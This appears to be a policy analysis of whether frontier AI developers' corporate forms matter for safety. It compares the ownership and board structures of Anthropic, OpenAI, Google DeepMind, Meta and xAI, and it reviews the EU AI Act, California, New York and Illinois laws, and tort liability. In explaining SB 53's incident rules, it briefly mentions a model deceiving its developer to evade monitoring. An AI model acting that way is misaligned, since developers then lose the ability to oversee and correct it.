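# Whether Corporate Form Matters for Frontier AI Safety Once Regulation Binds

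## The question and the companies' corporate forms

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the amount of arithmetic used to train a single model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are among the best known. They do similar work on similar hardware and compete for the same customers, but their legal forms differ widely. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Google DeepMind is a unit of the listed group Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through his voting power, and xAI now belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company.

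One view is that law, liability and mandatory testing make these differences secondary for safety, because it hardly matters who owns a company if every company has to pass the same test. The opposing view is that internal structure shapes what companies lobby for, disclose and do before rules exist, and continues to shape their conduct wherever the rules leave them discretion.

Corporate form here means the legal type of a company, together with who holds the votes and who can appoint or remove its directors. Internal governance means the people, bodies and procedures inside the company that decide whether to train, use or release a model. A chief executive can often change internal governance with a memo, while a change of form usually takes a charter amendment and a vote. A binding rule is a legal duty in force that makes a company do something it would not otherwise have done, because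 a breach is likely to be discovered and have serious consequences. A statute is not binding on a company if it requires only what the company already does or if nobody enforces it.

### A model that fails a test

Suppose a developer has nearly finished a new model. Its safety framework, the published document that sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards, limits how much help a model may give to someone breaking into an electricity network. In the last week of testing, the model exceeds that limit. The engineers think they can fix the problem in two months, but a rival plans to launch in three weeks. Somebody has to choose between releasing the model as it is, releasing it with a hasty patch, and waiting.

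At OpenAI it is fairly clear who decides whether to release a model. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risk and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or his designee decides. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent can halt the release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. Stokel-Walker could not find a clear answer for Anthropic in the prospectus for its share sale. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told him that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on such decisions.

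If a law forbids the release of any model above a fixed capability limit, and outside testers check, then Altman, Zuckerberg and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei must all make the same release decision, whatever their company's corporate form. A weaker law might require each developer to write a risk plan and follow it, an approach known as management-based regulation. The company would then have chosen the limit that the model broke, and the people who control the company could have set it higher last year or may revise it next month. Under a law that only makes the company pay for harm afterwards, the decision-makers weigh possible damages against two months of lost sales, and it matters whose money is at stake. Whether regulation makes corporate form irrelevant therefore depends on the type of regulation.

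### Three claims that often run together

"Corporate form matters" can mean that form matters before rules exist, when the outcome depends on who decides and to whom they answer. Evidence for or against this claim would come from what differently structured companies did in years or areas that no law covered.

The claim that corporate form matters can also mean that companies with different owners behave differently even when a statute applies, either because the statute leaves them choices or because enforcement is patchy. People who argue that regulation makes form secondary are denying this claim, but not that form mattered before the statute, though people often argue as if they were denying both.

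The claim that corporate form matters can also mean that form affects what the rules become. Companies lobby legislators, and legislators sometimes copy practices that companies have already published. A founder who controls the vote may support a strict bill that ordinary shareholders would have told him to oppose, or may just as well oppose one that they would have tolerated.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. If a licensing law were so strict that every developer acted alike, corporate form would make no difference under the rules. But if the law was strict because one company's trustees had pushed its managers to support it, form would have made a large difference to the outcome. Or form might matter only before the law takes effect, in which case the size of the effect depends on how long that period lasts.

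Founders choose their company's corporate form, which complicates all of this evidence. Founders who worry about AI are more likely to set up a trust to oversee them, so a company with a trust may be cautious entirely because of its founders.

### The legal devices

**Public benefit corporation.** A PBC is an ordinary business corporation except that its directors have a different duty. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the form lets directors pursue stockholders' financial interests alongside a specific mission in the charter and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated the difference with Musk's purchase of Twitter (Associated Press, via Boston 25 News). Twitter's directors might have thought Musk the wrong owner for a public forum,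 but he offered so much more than their advisers' valuation that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a PBC could have considered factors other than price.

The duty is hard to enforce, however. In Delaware only stockholders, not people harmed by the product, can sue over the balancing, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Courts also give directors wide latitude in how they balance. In practice PBC status does much more to protect a board that wants to hold back a model than to force a reluctant board to do so.

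**Nonprofit parent.** A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors must serve its charitable purpose. It can be a company's parent by owning shares, holding a special power over the board, or both. The OpenAI Foundation has a 26% stake in OpenAI's commercial company. It can also appoint and remove every director of that company, as Stokel-Walker reports and a memorandum with California's attorney general confirms. This arrangement is weakened by the overlap between the two boards, which share many members. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has partly addressed this concern. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board as a nonvoting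 observer.

**Dual-class shares.** Dual-class stock lets a company raise money from outside investors without handing them control, because the shares held by its founders or other insiders carry extra votes. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports, citing data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Dual-class stock can help or hurt safety, because a founder with a majority of the votes can give up a quarter's revenue to fix a model, or ship it over everyone's objections, without fearing for his job.

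A **controlled company** is a Nasdaq-listed company in which one person, group or firm holds more than half of the votes for directors. It may skip some of the exchange's governance requirements, including an independent nominating committee. Anthropic qualifies, and according to a Reuters report in The Standard, it is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee.

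### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The sale closed the next day and totaled 1,127,000,000 Class A shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). At that price, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion based on shares outstanding, or $1.5 trillion fully diluted, according to The Tech Portal.

The buyers got almost no say in how Anthropic is run. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that it filed with the US securities regulator in October, the company describes five classes of common stock. Class A, the public's class, has one vote a share. Class N has the same economic rights but no votes, except where the law requires them, and mostly belongs to business partners such as Amazon and Google. Employees other than the co-founders get Class E, which votes on a few limited matters.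 Nearly all the power lies in the two remaining classes, each of which consists of a single share with no economic value:

- Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven of Anthropic's co-founders, holds the Class F share. It casts 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of financially disinterested trustees, holds the Class T share. Through it the trustees elect and remove the "Class T directors", who make up a majority of the board.

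Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that any four of the seven founders can decide how the Class F share votes. If they cannot form a majority, Lichtenberg writes, the share follows the split among Class A holders. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days. The Standard reports that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile buyer's efforts to replace them.

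Press accounts differ on how many directors the trust controls. Stokel-Walker and The Tech Portal say it controls four of the seven seats. According to the Associated Press account on Boston 25 News, the trust elects three directors and the other shareholders, among whom the founders hold a majority, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that person's appointment or removal. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, which the founders will probably control.

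The cover of the prospectus fits either version, since Anthropic writes there only that the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove the Class T directors. The Associated Press account is probably right, because it is more specific and because *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi), a blogger's close reading of the whole filing, also treats one of the trust's seats as "trickier" than the rest. The simpler count may be a holdover from before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous writer's analysis of the company's charter as of early October, counted four seats for the trust, two for common shareholders and one for preferred investors.

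Under that older arrangement, a vacancy left the trust for months without the board majority it was entitled to, though no rule had changed. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's four directors, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. The board was therefore split between three trust directors and three others, and under the charter the chief executive breaks a tie.

In the failed-test example, the trustees cannot order a delay, and according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the prospectus gives them no direct power to dismiss Dario Amodei either. Trustees who disagree with the board can replace directors, but Gadinis told the Associated Press that this would take effort and that they "may not be able to remove a majority." If the seventh seat works as the Associated Press describes, he is right, because the trustees can replace only three of the seven directors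 on their own.

They have some softer means of influence. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both of whom loops lists as the trust's choices. The October charter also required the company to notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model.

Others can also override or end the trust. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures and noted that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can now overrule it. The trust agreement was still private when loops wrote in October, so outsiders had to infer much of this from the charter.

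### Who controls what

The table compares the five companies as of late November 2026. For Google DeepMind and xAI, the relevant votes are those in the parent company.

| Company | Legal form | Majority of votes | Who appoints directors | Who can stop a release | Form last changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed PBC with a mission trust | Founder LLC, 50.1% on general matters | The trust elects most of the board, though one seat probably needs the nominating committee's consent; the founders' votes decide the rest | No body clearly named in the prospectus; the board could, and the trust only by changing directors | November 2026: listing and founders' share |
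| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit parent | No majority owner when it became a PBC; the Foundation has 26% of the equity | The OpenAI Foundation, every seat | The chief executive by default; the Foundation's safety committee can overrule him | October 2025: conversion to a PBC |
| Google DeepMind | Unit of Alphabet, a listed corporation | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, just over half if they vote together | Alphabet's shareholders, so in effect Page and Brin | Google's management | April 2023: merger with Google Brain |
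| Meta | Listed corporation | Mark Zuckerberg, about 61% | Zuckerberg's votes | Management, and finally Zuckerberg | 2012: listing |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a listed corporation | Elon Musk | Musk's votes | Management, and finally Musk | February 2026: purchase by SpaceX |

In every row, managers make the initial decision. OpenAI is the only one of the five companies where a body outside management has explicit power to halt a particular model, and that power rests on an agreement with a state official. It is unclear whether such powers hold under pressure, since most of the OpenAI directors who fired Altman in November 2023 were gone soon after he returned four days later.

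OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015, added a capped-profit subsidiary in 2019, and turned its commercial operations into a PBC in October 2025. An expert interviewed by Fortune said that if this structure got in the way of a good valuation when OpenAI goes public, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. The listing is on hold for now, and Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Altman attributed the delay to safety concerns.

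Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and for years afterwards DeepMind's leaders negotiated for a legal structure that would give them more independence from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended those talks. In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI group, Google Brain. Today the combined unit, Google DeepMind, has no trust or charter purpose of its own, so objections to a release go through an ordinary corporate hierarchy.

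Meta is the simplest case. Zuckerberg's Class B shares carry ten votes each, and The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* cites his arrangement as a familiar example of a structure now common in technology companies. No outside body picks any of Meta's directors. Meta concentrates far more control in one person than Anthropic does, since four Anthropic founders must agree before the Class F share can move and the trust picks directors of its own.

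xAI did once have a public purpose in its legal form. Musk's company incorporated in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the PBC. In August 2025 CNBC reported, from Nevada state records, that xAI had dropped the status by 9 May 2024. At that time Musk was suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its nonprofit mission. xAI merged with the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026.

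Before SpaceX went public, Musk held nearly four-fifths of the votes, according to its filings with the US communications regulator. The June 2026 listing is unlikely to have ended his majority. The Tech Portal reports that SpaceX raised $85.7 billion at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion, so it sold less than 5% of the company.

These forms also differ in how hard they are to abandon. xAI gave up its benefit status without a public announcement, and the press took more than a year to notice. OpenAI could not complete its 2025 conversion until the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object. Stokel-Walker writes that any change to Anthropic's structure needs substantial agreement from several parties. Four of the seven founders would be enough to decide how the largest block of votes among those parties is cast.

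## What the laws require and what they leave to the company

Six laws govern, or will govern once in effect, how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk: the European Union's AI Act, three Californian acts (SB 53, SB 813 and AB 1405), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. A company cannot change these laws the way it can amend its charter with the necessary approvals. The laws impose the same safety duties on a PBC, a founder-controlled company and a subsidiary.

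Those duties fall into four kinds. A disclosure duty requires a company to publish or report information. A process duty requires it to follow a procedure, such as assessing a model before release. An audit duty requires it to let an independent body check its work. A substantive limit forbids it to train or release a model that is too dangerous by a standard the company did not set.

### California's SB 53

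Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, became the template for the other American laws. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), covers developers above the 10^26 threshold and places heavier duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. That figure includes the revenue of any company that controls the developer or shares an owner with it, so a group cannot avoid the heavier duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

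A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics. These include the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards that apply at those thresholds, the use of outside evaluators and the internal governance that puts the framework into practice. The company describes its own approach to each topic, and the act sets no thresholds and prescribes no safeguards. A company could therefore comply with the act even if its framework rarely calls for outside evaluators.

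When it releases a model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

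The act defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or loss of control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is hurt. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. A model breaking into another company's computers and doing $10 million of damage would usually not count.

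Suppose the developer with the failed test is subject to SB 53. It may not ignore the limit in its framework, because the act requires developers to follow their own frameworks. But its managers can raise the limit, unless the framework restricts how they may change it. They then have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so they can release the model before explaining the change. The company must publish a summary of its test results by release day, which makes the change harder to hide. However, it may redact the summary to protect trade secrets or security.

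Only the attorney general can sue over a breach, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The act does not define what counts as one violation. For the smallest company in the "large" category, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue. Anthropic raised about 93,500 times that $1 million maximum in its share sale.

By this report's definition, SB 53 binds only in part. The legislature found that the major developers had already voluntarily published frameworks, though not all of them reported consistently. For a company that already had a framework, SB 53 adds a legal duty to follow it, a requirement to report incidents and a ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

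Large developers must give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, and must pass the reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter, except to anyone a report accuses. Every board therefore receives similar information, but corporate form determines whom the directors answer to. At Anthropic, the trust chose some of the directors who read these reports, while at Meta, Zuckerberg's votes elected all of them.

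### The limit that New York repealed

New York's legislature passed a substantive limit in the first version of the RAISE Act, which barred a large developer from deploying a model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm." That version, preserved in Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, also required appropriate safeguards against that risk and test records detailed enough for outsiders to replicate the tests.

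MultiState's June 2025 analysis, *New York's AI safety bill faces uncertain fate*, described the ban as covering models that the developer itself judged too risky, and gave the threshold for critical harm as 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damages. The codified text did not make the developer's own judgement the test, so the state could have argued in court that a company had judged wrongly. The developer would still have decided first, because the section did not require approval before release.

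The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that article with one close to SB 53. It dropped the ban on release and the duty to keep replicable test records. An earlier amendment had already removed the requirement for outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

The new version is stricter than California's in some respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours to a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. A company that wants a different schedule for its internal-risk summaries needs the office's agreement. The department can also add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, as MultiState notes. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the deal in December 2025, her office put the penalties at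 up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Auditors in Illinois and California

Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with the California and New York laws, which rely mainly on developers' self-reporting.

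Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* mostly repeats SB 53, but from 2028 it also requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor has access to unredacted documents, but the company can require the auditor to read them on company premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

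The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the act's framework section and assesses its internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff real authority over implementation. If managers had released the model in breach of their own limit, the auditor should discover it. If they had raised the limit first and published a justification, the auditor could recommend a better policy but would have no breach to report. The audit is also annual, so it may come long after the release. Still, it reduces one difference between companies, because discovering a breach no longer depends on whether the board wants to look for it.

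A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue under the act.

California took a different approach in September 2026. SB 813, which Newsom approved on 9 September according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has the state qualify and designate "independent verification organizations" that can assess AI systems. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. These acts build a supply of trustworthy assessors, but neither CIO Dive nor ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* mentions any requirement that developers hire one.

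An early draft of SB 813 gave companies a strong incentive to seek certification, which would have removed most of their legal exposure. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) shows that the draft would have granted civil immunity for harm caused by models that a designated private body had certified.

### What the states ask about owners

From 1 January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without filing a disclosure statement that identifies the developer's owners. The text gives the regulator no ground for refusing a model because it is dangerous, even though the filing requirement resembles a licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

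The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets out the ownership disclosure rules, and Illinois uses nearly the same wording. A privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it or did so in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it must list only holders of 50% or more.

OpenAI, still private, must therefore name the OpenAI Foundation and every other large holder. Meta might name nobody, since Zuckerberg holds most of the votes but a much smaller share of the equity, and neither act specifies whether votes count as an "interest". For the same reason, it is unclear whether the rule covers Anthropic's Founder LLC, whose power comes entirely from votes. Listed companies already report their large holders to the securities regulator, which may explain why the rule for them is lighter. Even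 so, a founder's control could be missing from the only state filings that deal with it.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further than the American laws. It applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based, and presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. All providers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content.

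The Act does not state how much risk is too much. The details are in a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both must still comply with the Act and show that they do in some other way.

A signatory to the safety chapter sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and commits not to proceed with a model that fails them. It also brings in independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and makes a suitable body, such as a board committee, responsible for overseeing systemic risk. The Code covers internal governance in some detail but does not specify who appoints the board.

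The Commission has much stronger powers than California's attorney general has under SB 53. Its AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. The Commission can require a provider to mitigate a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the failed-test example, the Commission could reject the managers' new limit, but only if it learned of the problem and acted before the release three weeks later.

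| Law | Disclosure | Process | Outside audit | Substantive limit on training or release | Who checks, and maximum penalty | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Documentation, training summary, serious incidents | Evaluate models, assess and mitigate systemic risk | Outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | No fixed limit; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a particular model | European Commission; 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Acceptable level of risk, unless the Commission intervenes |
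| California SB 53 | Framework, release reports, incidents within 15 days | Follow and review its own framework | None | None | Attorney general; $1 million per violation | Thresholds, safeguards, release |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | None described for developers | None described for developers | State designates verifiers and registers auditors | None described | Designated verifiers; no penalty described for developers | Apparently, whether to hire a verifier |
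| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Framework, release reports, owners, incidents within 72 hours | Follow and review its own framework | None | None; repealed in 2026 | Office in the Department of Financial Services; $1 million, then $3 million | Thresholds, safeguards, release |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework, release reports, owners, incidents within 72 hours | Follow and review its own framework | Yearly from 2028 | None | Auditor, state emergency agency and attorney general; $1 million, then $3 million | Thresholds, safeguards, release |

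None of the six laws sets a level of danger above which a company may not train or release a model. One of them, the EU AI Act, lets a regulator stop a particular model. The three American framework laws hold a company to limits that its own managers wrote.

### Federal law

No federal statute imposes comparable safety duties on frontier developers. An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July.

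The same two sponsors had released a discussion draft in June that would have required public frameworks and imposed liability of up to $1 million a day for breaking its safety requirements. It would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan's office wrote that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the federal standards.

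The FRONTIER Act's clause on state law is narrower. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable law, rules for those who deploy or use AI, protections for minors and state procurement rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). On that description, a state ban on releasing dangerous models might survive because it falls outside those three areas, but another state's copy of the Illinois audit rule might not.

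On 19 November, Trahan proposed turning the clause into a floor, so that federal law would override only state laws that are less protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full text was still unreleased. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises Politico's reporting that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

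Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January, so she will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority. Lau and colleagues mention a business group, Leadership Now Project, that wants the government to have authority to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. None of the American frontier AI laws provides that authority.

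The administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without an act of Congress. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has that power. While suits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending, Colorado replaced its broader 2024 AI Act with a law based on notices. EPIC complained that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements.

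SB 53 also has a smaller exception. It does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A company with federal contracts could therefore have fewer obligations under SB 53 than a rival without them.

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so a company could drop its auditor next year without breaking the law. The commitments also depend heavily on corporate form, because a board committee is only as independent as the people who appoint the board allow.

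### A direct order to one company

The federal government can restrict a model without an AI statute of this kind. In June 2026 a federal order barred foreign access to one of Anthropic's models for about two weeks. Neither Anthropic's public benefit charter nor its trust exempted it. The same order to Meta or xAI would have bound Zuckerberg or Musk.

This is the clearest American case of a direct limit overriding corporate form. But it was a brief order to a single company about who could use a model, so we cannot tell from it how an industry would behave under a general limit on danger. Corporate form could still affect how hard a company fights such an order, or whether it offers the government a compromise first.

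### Liability without an AI statute

Developers also remain subject to ordinary law, because SB 53, the Illinois act and New York's statute (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, 2026) all leave existing rights and remedies in place. Complying with one of these acts therefore does not in itself protect a company from a lawsuit by someone its model has harmed.

To win a negligence suit, the injured person must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused their injury. Under a well-known American test from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). If waiting two months would cost the developer $400 million, and releasing the model now creates a 1% chance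 of a $50 billion attack on the grid, P times L is $500 million, so a reasonable company would wait. Juries rarely have numbers like these, but the developer's failed safety test would be in evidence.

The plaintiff would still face obstacles. Because the attacker committed the crime, a court may hold the developer responsible only if such misuse was foreseeable, though the failed test would help to prove that it was. Many courts also refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases, so a factory that lost a week's production in the blackout might recover nothing.

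Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective design or inadequate warnings, sometimes without proof that it was careless. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app proceed against its maker, Character Technologies. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026.

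Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, and it is mainly states and cities that sue over it. They can ask a court to make a company pay to clean up a widespread harm without proving each victim's case separately. Governments won large settlements from opioid makers this way, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that the state had stretched the doctrine too far. A government suing over an AI-assisted cyberattack would face the same objection.

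All three routes lead to a claim against the company that made the model, whether it is a PBC or Alphabet, and its shareholders ordinarily risk only what they invested. If a developer's published framework sets a strict limit, keeping to it is good evidence of reasonable care, but breaking it gives the plaintiff evidence against the developer. A legal department worried about liability therefore has a reason to recommend a looser limit, and the American framework laws leave the company free to adopt one.

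## Economic and legal arguments for and against form mattering

People who study AI companies disagree about what follows from the freedom these laws leave developers. Some conclude that only government can impose the constraints that are missing, while others conclude that the people and procedures inside the company matter even more.

### Who holds each view

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who want government to act, have firsthand experience of how a mission-bound structure can fail. As directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, they voted to fire Sam Altman in November 2023 and lost their seats when he returned. In a May 2024 article for The Economist, which Time quoted, they praised companies' attempts to govern themselves but predicted that without outside oversight "this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable", especially when the profits at stake are immense. Daniel Colson, who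 runs the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told Time that governing AI "is not something that any corporate governance structure is adequate for."

None of them shows that good law would make structure irrelevant. They say that structure is not enough on its own. Colson also told Time that he thought Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's, which suggests he thinks structure makes some difference. Concluding that structure is secondary would require a further claim about how much of a company's conduct can be observed and controlled through law.

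Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, comes close to the opposite view in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), slides for a July conference in Hamburg. He argues that corporate law already serves as AI law because companies make the most consequential decisions about AI, such as those on training, safety testing and release. On his account, corporate form determines who has authority, the directors' duty of oversight forces them to pay attention, and securities law forces listed companies to be candid. None of this specifies how safe a model has to be, and companies fill that gap with internal rules. Microsoft, his main example, has a binding internal standard for AI products and a review process that has handled more than 900 sensitive cases.

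Gadinis also claims that legislators copy these internal rules, and that the EU's AI Act largely reproduces Microsoft's arrangement. The resemblance is weak evidence, because European product-safety law relied on risk assessments and documentation long before Microsoft had an AI policy. California's SB 53 is better evidence, because it required the frameworks that the major developers were already publishing.

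The duty of oversight comes from Delaware case law. In *Caremark* (1996) a judge wrote that directors may be liable if they make no real attempt to monitor whether their company obeys the law. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the state's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no system for overseeing food safety. A 2023 ruling about McDonald's extended the duty to officers. Meson (2026), in *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty*, argues that any decision to build or deploy AI now triggers the duty. Gadinis adds that outside lawsuits can trigger it too, since a board can hardly dismiss a danger as ordinary business risk once a jury has found the product's design unsafe. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury made such a finding against Meta and YouTube, over addictive features that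 had harmed a teenage user.

This shows that corporate law matters, but not that the choice of corporate form does, because the duty applies to ordinary Delaware corporations and PBCs alike. The duty is also easy to meet, since a board that receives a warning, discusses it and releases the model anyway has probably complied. Gadinis's only claim about form is that it gives decision-makers more freedom without telling them how to use it.

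Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would have the law focus on the company instead of its models. He points out that developers now update models almost weekly, and that many model-based thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability in a later stage of training. He would let government authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers that chose to join. A developer that met a certifier's heightened standard of care would be protected from tort suits over its customers' misuse of its models. An early draft of California's SB 813 contained a similar trade.

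Of all these writers, Frazier (2025) puts the most weight on corporate form. In *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, he proposes a federal charter for frontier developers, under which a single authority such as Congress would review and approve each company's structure. He thinks state attorneys general, on whom OpenAI's restructuring depended in 2025, lack the resources and political will to do this.

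### A model with two companies

How far the law can reach is easier to discuss with a small model. The numbers are invented, so only the pattern matters.

A company chooses a level of safety effort, s, between 0 and 1. Effort costs s²/2, so each extra step costs more than the one before. Expected harm to outsiders is 0.8(1 − s). Someone who bore both the cost of effort and all the harm would choose s = 0.8, because beyond that point extra effort costs more than the harm it prevents.

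The company bears only part of the harm. Let θ be the share it expects to pay for, and let λ be how much its decision-makers care about the rest, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as about their own money). Together these give harm a weight of w = θ + λ(1 − θ), and the company minimises

s²/2 + w · 0.8(1 − s).

An extra unit of effort costs s and is worth 0.8w to the company, so it chooses s = 0.8w.

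Steven Shavell explained one reason θ may be below 1 in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). No court can make a company pay more than it has, so a company that can pay at most $500 billion will treat a $2 trillion disaster as if it cost $500 billion. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, and its θ for that disaster is 0.25. Alphabet could easily pay for a $1 billion accident, so the problem arises for the big developers only with enormous harms, though those worry people most. θ also falls when victims cannot prove who harmed them, or when courts refuse to compensate purely financial losses.

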